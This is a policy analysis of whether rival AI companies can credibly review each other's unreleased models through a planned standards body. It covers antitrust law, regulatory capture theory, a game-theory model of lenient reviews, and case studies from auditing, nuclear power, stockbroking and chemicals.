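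Hassabis's suggestion that the standards body might coordinate a slowdown is legally riskier still, because competitors who agree to develop products more slowly are directly limiting competition. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work, but the court refused to accept a defense that competition itself was dangerous.

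Government supervision can give industry self-regulation some protection from competition law. Courts have held that securities law displaces competition law in some areas that the SEC closely supervises, which helps stock exchanges and brokers regulate themselves. The version of the AI body discussed in July, with the SEC in charge, might have gained similar protection if Congress had given the agency that role. SAFA has no government oversight, so it cannot claim that protection. Trump's praise for "self-policing" does not exempt it from competition law, and a later administration or an excluded competitor could still sue.

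Congress has reduced the antitrust risk for some joint work. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the government of its activities can limit its liability to the actual damage instead of three times that amount. But the organisation has to follow fair and open procedures, and the law does not protect the companies that take part in the organisation. Fully protecting them would require a new statute, which would also let Congress set conditions.

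Without one, the legally safest course is for competitors to pay for the testing, have independent staff run it, and not see the results until release. The testers would still have the companies' money and computing power, but would lose much of their engineers' knowledge of where to look.

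## Why review by rivals might be captured

Even if the law let AI companies review each other's unreleased models, the reviews might not be honest. A company whose model will soon be reviewed has a reason to go easy on a competitor now. It also has a reason to be harsh, since delaying the competitor's release may bring it customers. Critics of self-regulation tend to call either outcome "capture", but researchers who study regulation use the word more narrowly.

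### What counts as capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, rejecting the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He listed four things an industry might want from the state's powers to tax, forbid and compel: subsidies, control over the entry of new competitors, measures against substitute products, and fixed prices. The article is now closely identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in it. Fifty years later, a reassessment in ProMarket still found the article worth reading but put overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

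Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a higher bar. In their definition, an industry captures regulation when its own intent and action turn the rules, or the way officials apply them, "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

- explain what the public interest is in this case, in terms that an opponent could show to be wrong
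- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry deliberately worked for this shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

Showing that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator, or that it benefited from regulation, does not meet this standard. Scholars have often cited an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, told a railroad president that the wise course with the new federal railroad commission was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view. They also quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find them.

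The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the purposes that Congress has written into law. That works for a government agency, but no statute sets the purpose of SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Strictly speaking, companies cannot capture a private body that was theirs from the start. But the term "capture" does apply once officials or customers rely on the body's verdicts to protect the public. Those verdicts can then be judged against whatever protection the companies promised.

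Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public still gains from regulation, though less than it should. Under strong capture, it would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. If an honest review would catch eight of every ten serious flaws and a lenient one catches three, the capture is weak, because three is better than none. But if Congress sees the lenient reviews and drops a law under which six would have been caught, the reviews have left the public worse off. Olney valued the railroad commission for much the same reason, since it satisfied the popular demand for supervision but did very little supervising.

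### Lenient verdicts with innocent causes

Suppose company A's engineers pass company B's model, and the model later helps someone attack a hospital. The engineers may have made an honest mistake. A long run of errors in B's favour would be stronger evidence of bias if honest mistakes were equally likely to help or hurt B. But testers who run out of time or prompts usually underestimate what a model can do, so even honest reviewers will pass too many dangerous models.

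Comparing A's reviewers with an independent team given the same time and access would be more informative. If A's reviewers missed 12 of 20 serious flaws and the independent team missed five of the same 20, the difficulty of testing would not explain the gap. Lack of skill might, but that would weaken the case for the scheme, since its main attraction is the reviewers' skill.

A's engineers may also have passed the model because they sincerely share B's view of which risks matter. The legal scholar James Kwak calls a related process cultural capture. Georgetown Law's *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes his argument that officials who identify with an industry adopt its norms, and that they may defer to industry staff who are better paid and better educated. Compared with such officials, A's engineers would probably defer less to B's, because they earn about as much,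 but identify with them more, because many of them have trained together or worked for the same employers.

Carpenter and Moss would count a shared outlook as capture only if companies had deliberately cultivated it for their own benefit and the public had suffered. This distinction matters more for assigning blame than for safety, because a reviewer who sincerely believes a danger is far-fetched will miss it just as surely as one who is doing a competitor a favour.

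Lobbying is different again. When Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body, he was openly trying to persuade someone who had the authority to decide and was free to ignore him. Legal lobbying can still be a means of capture if it keeps moving decisions away from the public interest, but one successful phone call does not show that it has.

### The argument, premise by premise

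The case for expecting capture in industry peer review has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Reviewers depend on the companies for information.
2. The same few companies review each other repeatedly.
3. Each company gains when others return its leniency.
4. Outsiders cannot check the verdicts.
5. Verdicts therefore drift towards the companies' interests.

There is good evidence that reviewers depend on companies for information. According to Nguyen and colleagues, developers decide whether to give outside evaluators access, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A developer that controls access can also punish a strict reviewer by offering less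 access next time. Carpenter and Moss mention models of capture in which broadly similar threats keep well-meaning regulators compliant.

But competitors depend less than any other outsiders on what they are told. They train similar models, own the computers and know which awkward questions to ask. A government tester might not notice that B had left out the results of an important internal test, while an engineer who runs that test at A would ask for them. This is a strong objection, and it turns the premise into an argument for peer review over government testing. However, knowing how models are generally trained doesn't tell A what happened when B trained this one, and B still decides how much of that A may see.

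The least controversial premise is that rivals would review each other repeatedly. Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, estimates in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) that a shared body for American frontier developers might have a dozen members. With new models arriving every few weeks, the same companies would review each other several times a year. But repeated dealings also build reputations, and a reviewer whose verdicts keep proving wrong loses credibility. Thomas adds that a small membership is easier to watch, so a leading AI company couldn't hide the way Bernie Madoff, who ran a huge investment fraud, hid among thousands of stockbrokers. Both points are sensible, but they assume that someone outside the group sees enough to notice a bad verdict.

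The premise that companies will return leniency is the most open to doubt. AI companies compete fiercely, and a strict review that delays a competitor's launch can benefit the reviewer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to go easy on the other in their 2025 exchange, but a harsh finding there delayed no launch and gave the other company little reason to retaliate. One exchange is too little evidence to tell whether AI companies trade lenient reviews, so for now the premise rests on theory.

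Outsiders would struggle to check a verdict before release, because the model, the test questions and often the report would be confidential. Once a model is on sale, academics, hobbyists and government institutes can test it, and may find within days a jailbreak that the reviewers missed. Testing after release works well for flaws that are easy to reproduce, but badly for behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, and not at all for models that a company uses only internally. Even when outsiders find a flaw, they may be unable to tell whether the reviewers overlooked it or kept quiet about it.

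Review by rivals would not necessarily be captured. Companies may have other interests that favour honest reviews, above all avoiding a disaster that leads to regulation of the whole industry. Other reviewers can be swayed too. The government's own centre has limited independence, given the informal reporting to a White House office that PBS News described. This doesn't show that peer review is sound, but the risk that competitors would be lenient is not enough to reject them if the available alternative is a small agency under political pressure.

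### A game with two companies

A simple game helps to show when returned leniency could last. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. In each round, two companies review each other's newest model, and each chooses to be lenient or strict. A strict review costs the reviewed company L, mainly through delay and repairs, and gains the reviewer g, mainly through customers won during the delay. With L = 100 and g = 30, one round gives these results, with A's first:

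| | B is lenient | B is strict |
|---|---|---|
| **A is lenient** | 0, 0 | −100, 30 |
| **A is strict** | 30, −100 | −70, −70 |

If the companies reviewed each other only once, both would be strict, because strictness adds 30 to the reviewer's result whatever the other company does. Each would end up with −70, although both would have had 0 if both had been lenient. So competitors have no natural tendency to be lenient with each other, but future rounds can give them a reason to be.

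Suppose each company stays lenient as long as the other does, but answers a single strict review with strict reviews for ever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the present one. A company that breaks the pattern gains g at once and then gets g − L in every later round, which is worth δ(g − L)/(1 − δ) today. Continued leniency is worth 0, so neither company gains by breaking the pattern as long as

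g + δ(g − L)/(1 − δ) ≤ 0, which simplifies to g ≤ δL.

With δ = 0.9, δL is 90, well above the 30 that a strict review would gain. A company that broke the pattern would gain 30 now and lose 630 later. Leniency would hold for any δ of 0.3 or more, so even rather impatient companies could sustain it. They would not need to sign or even discuss an agreement, so intent would be very hard to prove by the standard of Carpenter and Moss.

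A possible disaster weakens this arrangement. Let each lenient pass raise the probability of an industry-wide disaster by p, and let the disaster cost each company H. Every lenient pass then costs both companies an expected pH. Under mutual leniency there are two such passes in each round, so each company loses 2pH per round. A company that breaks the pattern still bears one pH in that round, from the other's lenient pass, and none afterwards. Leniency now holds only if

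−2pH/(1 − δ) ≥ g − pH + δ(g − L)/(1 − δ), which simplifies to g + (1 + δ)pH ≤ δL.

With the same numbers, leniency holds as long as 30 + 1.9pH is at most 90, which means pH can be at most about 31.6.

Suppose one unit is $1 million and the disaster would cost each company $10 billion. Leniency then holds if a lenient pass raises the probability of disaster by less than about 0.32 percentage points, or roughly one in 316. It would easily survive an increase of a tenth of a point, but at a full point the companies' fear of disaster would keep the reviews strict. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, so the companies' behaviour would depend on what they believed about the risk, and each has an interest in believing that its own models are safe.

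The companies also count only their own losses. If the disaster cost everyone else $500 billion, a lenient review that raised its probability by 0.1 percentage points would cost the rest of the world an expected $500 million. That is five times what a strict review costs the company under review, yet both companies would still be lenient.

The game is simplified. It sets L, the loss from a strict review, at 100 whether or not the model is dangerous, but a company with a sound model has less to fear from an honest reviewer. If L fell below about 33 for either company, that company would gain by being strict, and mutual leniency would end. The game also assumes that each company sees exactly how strict the other has been, but a strict verdict might only mean that the model was bad. Mutual strictness is stable too, because a company that turned lenient alone would lose 30 and gain nothing. The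 calculation therefore shows that competitors could sustain leniency without an agreement, but not that they would.

### Harsh reviews and standards that keep competitors out

A reviewer in this game can be strict without being honest. If a month's delay let the reviewer win a large contract, g might be 95 instead of 30. That is more than δL, so the companies would give each other harsh reviews indefinitely, even when the models were safe. Models would get plenty of scrutiny, but the public would wait longer for useful products, and a reviewer's warning would mean little because everyone would suspect the motive.

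A company that has just built its first frontier model may not yet review anyone, so it cannot respond to a harsh review with one of its own. Established companies could therefore be lenient with each other and harsh with newcomers. Carpenter and Moss call such leniency corrosive capture, which weakens rules that an industry finds costly, and such harshness entry-barrier capture, which uses rules to keep competitors out.

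Stigler expected industries with enough political power to seek control over entry, and he gave an example of how a safety rule can provide it. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana set limits on truck loads that concern for the roads cannot explain. Trucks that served only one railroad station, and so did not compete with the trains, could carry 14,000 pounds, while those that served two or more could carry only 7,000.

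His wider evidence is less clear. Across the 48 states, weight limits were tighter where railroads carried freight over shorter distances, which is where trucks competed with them most strongly. But limits were also tighter where a smaller share of roads had good surfaces, and protecting bad roads from heavy trucks is sensible. Both the railroads' interest and the public's probably shaped the limits.

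AI standards could likewise both improve safety and exclude competitors. There is a real safety argument for requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release, but this rule would be easy for OpenAI to meet and would exclude every competitor that releases open-weight models. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a large company's support for the rule does not prove capture. The evidence would be stronger if large companies rejected an alternative rule that gave the same protection and let more competitors in.

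Standards can also exclude small companies simply by being expensive to meet. Critics of certification fear this, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. Even worthwhile rules can have this effect. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman gives the example of requiring companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms handle far better than small innovators. He also blames the American banking reforms of 2010 for the exit of many smaller banks.

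Thomas thinks this danger is smaller in AI because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so complying with safety rules adds little to the barrier to entry. He is largely right about companies that train such models from scratch, but less convincing about a small company that adapts someone else's open model and ends up above the threshold, or about rules that an open-weight developer could not meet however much it spent.

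Stigler also found that political control can help small firms. When the American government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Small firms have voters and local politicians behind them, so they count for more in a political decision than in a market. A private body doesn't face that political pressure, so if SAFA's founders write its standards among themselves, small developers will lose a protection that even a clumsy government agency might have given them.

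Critics of the largest companies therefore see the competition-law problem as a useful safeguard. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". That goes further than the evidence supports, because competition law does make joint safety work risky. But unless Congress wrote it narrowly, an exemption would also protect companies that used a review to delay a competitor.

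Many start-ups seem untroubled so far. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) described founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October as "ebullient" about the White House's reluctance to regulate. The White House accord on audits and internal controls also places no requirements on companies that did not sign it. Start-ups might feel differently if their customers began to demand a certificate.

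### Wheeler's case against self-regulation

Ties to an industry do not prove capture. Tom Wheeler, a persistent critic of self-regulation in AI, ran the trade associations of the cable and wireless industries before he chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama. As chairman, he imposed rules on internet providers that both associations fought in court.

In February, Wheeler argued in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026) that protecting the public takes rules, because without them companies can "act unilaterally in their own interest". He conceded that legislating during a technological change is risky, since lawmakers tend to describe the future in terms of what they already know. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), he again wrote that AI companies need to make decisions with the public interest in mind. When the White House announced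 its accord with the companies, he objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that it let them define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The deadlines the White House published in December support that objection. Each company sets its own minimum standards, which are due in January, and the timetable includes no date for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan reported. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

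Control over scope is a more serious problem for peer review than dishonest reviewers. If the companies decide which dangers count, they can leave out an important one, and even honest reviewers may never look for it. Comparing hit rates would not reveal the omission, because reviewers would have given no verdicts on that danger.

Wheeler and Levin (2024), in *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, wanted regulators to encourage companies to collaborate on safety without enabling alliances against competitors. They proposed a supervised process for developing standards, continuing oversight of whether companies comply, and a market that rewards companies that exceed the standards.

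In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The accord is at least a start, and it came faster than any statute would have.

Thomas, writing in April before Wheeler's recent articles, makes a fuller case for giving the industry a large role. He argues that competition makes companies cut corners. Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new models because competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI shortened its testing before release. Binding rules for every company would remove the disadvantage of being careful. The companies also have the information needed to write good rules, and they can update those rules much faster than Congress can. Thomas accepts that capture is a real concern but replies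 that every arrangement faces it, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. A formal process with public comment would at least let outsiders see what the companies were asking for.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks government testing would be free of industry influence, but it is a poor defence of SAFA or the accord because Thomas does not defend voluntary self-regulation. He wants Congress to make membership compulsory and to create an agency that can overrule the industry body. If the body failed to act against a dangerous model, the agency could go to court to suspend the model. A plan from the Cato Institute (2026), which is usually wary of regulation, also places a federal agency above any self-regulatory organisation for AI. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding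 enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

Wheeler and Thomas both want government supervision, and neither trusts lawmakers to set the technical details in advance. They differ mainly in how much of the rules they would let companies write. In Thomas's plan, every member company would have a seat on the industry body's board, alongside independent directors, and company staff could help write the rules for audits. Nguyen and colleagues are warier of relying on a board's make-up. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for ratings of their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn of "composition drift", in which the public's representatives on a board acquire conflicts of interest.

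In the two-company game, a supervising agency could deter lenient passes by penalising them. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 60 for each lenient pass would be enough if the agency caught every one, even if the companies expected no disaster. If it caught one in four, the penalty would have to exceed 240. To catch any, the agency would need experts who could recognise a lenient review, and the shortage of such experts is the main reason for turning to competitors.

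## How industry peer review worked in other industries

American auditors, nuclear operators, stockbrokers and chemical companies have all policed themselves, with varying amounts of government supervision. Peer review among auditors, which ended badly, is the closest match to what AI companies are considering, because competing firms went into each other's offices and published a verdict. There is also more evidence about it than about the others.

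### Auditors reviewing auditors

An auditor checks a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them. After a series of accounting scandals in the 1970s, Congress held hearings, and the profession's own body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), set up a peer review programme that required firms auditing public companies to be reviewed every three years. About 1,200 firms belonged by the end, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). The board, a panel of five prominent outsiders, oversaw the reviews. It appointed its own members and staff, but the audit firms' dues paid for it.

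An audit firm could ask the AICPA to appoint a review team, use an association of accounting firms, or pick another audit firm itself. Firms picked another firm in 914 of the 1,001 reviews that Hilary and Lennox (2005) studied in *The credibility of self-regulation*. The AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and Hilary and Lennox found no breaches of that rule. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of working papers to judge the firm's system for controlling quality, but they did not redo any audits. Their opinion was public and could be clean, unmodified but with some weaknesses listed, modified (for serious weaknesses) or adverse (for very serious ones).

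In late 2001 Deloitte & Touche was finishing its peer review of Arthur Andersen, another of the five largest accounting firms. Less than a week before the closing meeting, one of Andersen's biggest clients, the energy company Enron, announced that it would correct four years of audited accounts. Deloitte extended its review, sampling other audits from the Houston office that had handled Enron and checking Andersen's guidance and training on the kinds of transaction involved. But it did not look at the Enron audits, because the programme's rules typically excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, and Andersen was now being sued over them.

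Deloitte passed Andersen in a peer review that covered 240 audits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reported that the review also found faults, including poor documentation on some audits and weak communication with clients' audit committees. Soon after the review, Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed later in 2002.

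The design of the review explains its result at least as well as favouritism between two large firms does. The rule on lawsuits excluded the one audit everybody cared about. Even without that rule, reviewers who picked 240 of a firm's 2,400 audits at random would have a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular one. The Public Oversight Board's account also makes favouritism less likely. The board's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review, visited most of the offices that Deloitte visited, and agreed with the verdict. The board's chairman had been an Andersen partner, but he had left in 1981.

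The firms' treatment of the board is better evidence of capture. In January 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations of the rules that keep auditors independent of their clients. The SEC had already asked the board to examine whether other firms were complying. In May the AICPA section that ran the programme refused to pay for the examination. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary and the board's longest-serving member, called the refusal "the worst incident in my 17 years".

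The firms then agreed to narrower reviews, but by January 2002 they still had not supplied documents the board requested the previous July. That month the SEC's chairman announced a plan for a new regulator without consulting the board, which voted to dissolve itself. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this episode is much closer to capture than the Andersen verdict, because the industry acted deliberately and its actions weakened the oversight.

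Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer, creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's own staff inspect the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints the board's members, and public companies, rather than auditors, pay the fees that fund it. Peer review continued mainly for audits of private companies.

### Did the opinions mean anything?

The Public Oversight Board acknowledged in 2002 that many people saw peer review as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". Hilary and Lennox tested whether the audit firms' clients took the reviewers' opinions seriously. They collected reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted how many public companies hired or dismissed each firm in the year after its review.

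| Opinion | Firms | Average change in clients | Firms with a net gain | Firms with a net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 453 | +3.5% | 60 | 29 |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% | 71 | 70 |
| Modified or adverse | 41 | −6.8% | 2 | 12 |

The opinions had no significant link to client gains and losses in the year before they came out, which suggests that clients were not already leaving the bad firms. Clients also reacted only to weaknesses that they could not have seen for themselves. Firms with clean opinions were less likely to have clients whose misleading accounts led to SEC enforcement, but this result is weaker than it seems because the SEC may have used the opinions to decide where to look. The main reason for doubt is that only 41 of the 1,001 opinions, about 4%, were modified or adverse.

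In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) extended the data to 2007 and compared peer review with the new public inspections. Their results support the earlier study and raise doubts about the reform. They found no detectable client reaction to 545 PCAOB reports, which give no overall grade and keep criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within a year. The PCAOB's inspectors seem to have valued the old peer review opinions, since they apparently inspected the firms with the worst opinions first. Of the previously peer-reviewed firms inspected in 2004, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in the next two years.

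Lennox and Pittman also found that audit firms changed reviewers more often after a bad review. Of the 26 firms that received a modified or adverse opinion, 18 (69%) used a different reviewer next time, compared with 283 of the 881 (32%) that received a better one. Reviewers who wanted repeat business therefore had a reason to be lenient, and the ban on two firms reviewing each other didn't remove it.

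The main disagreement comes from Zhang and Gunny's *The Association between Earnings Quality and Regulatory Report Opinions in the Accounting Industry*, which examined clients' accounts instead of their hiring decisions. It tested whether audit firms with good opinions had clients whose profits depended less on accounting choices and were more informative to investors. This was true for PCAOB reports but not for peer review opinions, so clients may have trusted opinions that were a poor guide to the quality of the accounts. But in the version of their research published in 2013, Gunny and Zhang found that PCAOB reports did not distinguish good from bad audits among the largest firms, which the board inspects every year. Public inspectors may have been better than competitors at judging small firms, but no better at judging the largest ones.

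Hilary and Lennox found that reviewers reported more problems when they competed with the firm under review, meaning that both were national firms or that they were within 50 miles of each other. The pattern was weaker but still present at 150 miles. The problems were probably real, since no reviewed firm disputed its findings in its written response. For AI, this is evidence against the fear that competitors will naturally protect each other, at least where they cannot review each other.

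Firms that reviewed others received better opinions in their own reviews. Good firms may have got more work as reviewers. But firms across the profession may also have done each other favours without any two trading them directly, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

All of this is weak evidence about very large firms. The median firm in the sample had 25 staff and one public client, and only seven firms were national. Hilary and Lennox also excluded Andersen because its review coincided with the scandal.

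The public inspector may now be weakening too. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, questions its latest results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms in 2024, but in only 8% in 2025. Kramer estimates that a fall that large had a one in 14,000 chance of happening at random. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The new chairman once worked at Ernst & Young, whose rate fell the most, from 28% to 5%. Kramer suspects that someone removed findings, but admits he is speculating about a confidential process. The firms had been improving for several years, so better audits probably explain some of the fall.

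### Nuclear power: inspection among hostages

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the reports private but reveals the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of a utility that owned a nuclear plant, calling chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO."

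The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of it. His main reason, which the title refers to, was that after Three Mile Island, utility executives believed another accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against every reactor. Each therefore had a direct interest in the safety of the worst plant in the country. In the repeated game described earlier, this is a very large shared loss from a disaster, which makes leniency hard to sustain.

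Rees didn't think peer pressure was enough on its own. His main example is Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where INPO had criticised the managers for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing report, and its top executives left. INPO understood what was wrong with the management, but it needed a regulator with the power to close the plant to make the owners listen.

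Insurance was a second source of pressure. The utilities jointly own a company that insures their plants, and it requires INPO membership and considers the plants' INPO grades when setting premiums. Devanney, a blogger hostile to the NRC, writes that it would be nearly impossible to get insurance for a plant outside INPO. He also stresses the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law, which he calls a "suicide pact". Under the act, all reactor operators contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

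A nuclear company can now owe a large sum for another company's accident. Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage to the public and the plant's own policy pays the first $500 million. If 95 reactors share the remaining $9.5 billion, each owes $100 million, so a company with ten reactors pays $1 billion even if all ten are safe. But when the utilities founded INPO in 1979, the law capped each reactor's contribution at $5 million per accident, so Devanney's pact was a minor expense. Fear of how regulators and the public would react better explains why the utilities acted so fast. The mutual insurance more likely helped to keep them committed.

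Claims Journal reported that American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Running time is an imperfect measure of safety, though, and INPO was not the only cause of the increase. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) linked a rise of about 10% in reactors' operating performance to the deregulation of electricity markets and the sale of plants to specialist operators. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through nearly the whole thickness of the reactor's steel lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

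Outsiders cannot check INPO's work as they could check the auditors' opinions. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Rees's judgement therefore depends on interviews and access that few others have had. INPO and the NRC also work closely together. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from May 2026, includes a part that INPO wrote about the industry's safety work. This cooperation is efficient, but it leaves the public relying on the NRC to say if INPO becomes too lenient.

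After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission asked whether the oil industry could create a body like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The commission was not proposing that oil companies replace the regulator.

### Stockbrokers: a private regulator under a public one

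FINRA, Hassabis's model for an AI standards body, is only loosely a form of peer review, because competitors do not inspect each other. Its full-time staff write rules for brokers, examine the brokers and punish violations. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' existing association merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange, but the arrangement goes back to a 1938 law.

More than 3,000 firms fund FINRA through fees that depend on things such as their income, staff numbers and trading. A firm that deals with the public generally has to belong, so it cannot leave in protest. Firms elect some members of FINRA's board, but its rules require more members from outside the industry than from within it. The SEC must approve most new rules, can inspect FINRA and hears appeals against its punishments. SAFA, the AI companies' planned standards body, would have none of this supervision.

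FINRA does punish its members. It fines and expels firms, and it bars individuals from the industry. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a trading app, to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, which was FINRA's largest penalty up to then. It also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which lets outsiders measure how well the system works.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used those records to do so, with mixed results. About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Around half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but many soon found work at another firm in the industry. A stricter regulator would presumably have barred more of them. Still, nobody could have done a similar study of INPO or the White House framework.

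FINRA's worst failures were in catching large frauds. Its own 2009 review found that it had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford years before the collapse of his scheme, which sold billions of dollars' worth of fraudulent certificates of deposit. FINRA also missed Bernie Madoff's fraud, although much of that took place in a business outside its authority. The SEC also missed both frauds for years despite repeated warnings, so these cases don't show that a purely public regulator would have done better.

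FINRA's powers are also less legally secure than its long history suggests. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised. An AI standards body with legal authority to block a model would probably face the same challenge.

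### Chemical companies: promises without sanctions

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry, afraid of new regulation, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. The industry's main trade association required its members to commit to principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, emergencies and worker safety. For many years companies reported on their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association did not expel those that fell behind.

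Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the data on toxic emissions that plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong. After the programme began, its members improved more slowly than non-members.

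This doesn't mean that Responsible Care caused pollution. Emissions fell across the industry, and members might have done even worse without the programme. It might also have led them to report more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. But if it had worked well, members should have improved faster than non-members, particularly since dirty plants usually have the cheapest improvements still to make. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared members' plants with similar non-member plants and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

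King and Lenox argue that a programme without sanctions attracts companies that want its good reputation without the expense of earning it. The public cannot tell which members are careful, so careless members benefit too. The association eventually required outside certification.

### Where frontier AI fits

| Industry | Number of firms | Shared liability | Public backstop | Sanctions | Record |
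|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing, to 2002 | About 1,200, with five giants | Little | SEC could inspect the review files | Public opinions; expulsion was rare | Informative to clients; failed at Andersen |
| Nuclear power | A few dozen at the start | Strong, through insurance and public reaction | NRC can shut a plant | Grades before peers; insurance; appeal to a company's directors | Probably the best of the four |
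| Stockbroking | More than 3,000 | Little | SEC approves rules and hears appeals | Fines and expulsion | Mixed |
| Chemicals, in the 1990s | Under 200 | Reputation only | Ordinary environmental law, separate from the programme | None in practice | Poor |
| Frontier AI, as planned for SAFA | About five, perhaps a dozen | Reputation, unevenly | None over the body | Not settled | None yet |

Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, especially since nuclear power had nearly all of them. The chemical case is the clearest warning, because fear of regulation after a terrible accident was not enough to make companies keep their promises. SAFA's founders have the same motive and have not said how they would enforce their standards.

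Frontier AI shares some of nuclear power's advantages. The leading companies are few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and their engineers know more about the technology than most officials. But having so few companies also makes it harder to keep them from reviewing each other. An audit firm that could not review its own reviewer had hundreds of other firms to choose from. Five AI companies form only ten pairs, so after a few rounds every company would have reviewed every other, even without direct swaps.

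The most important difference between AI and nuclear power is competition. In INPO's early years most utilities had a local monopoly, so an engineer from Georgia gained nothing by delaying a reactor in Illinois, and utilities could share lessons without losing customers. AI companies sell to the same customers, so a month's delay for one helps the others. Auditing is a better comparison, and its record suggests that competitors can review each other strictly and accurately, but those reviewers could not delay anyone's product.

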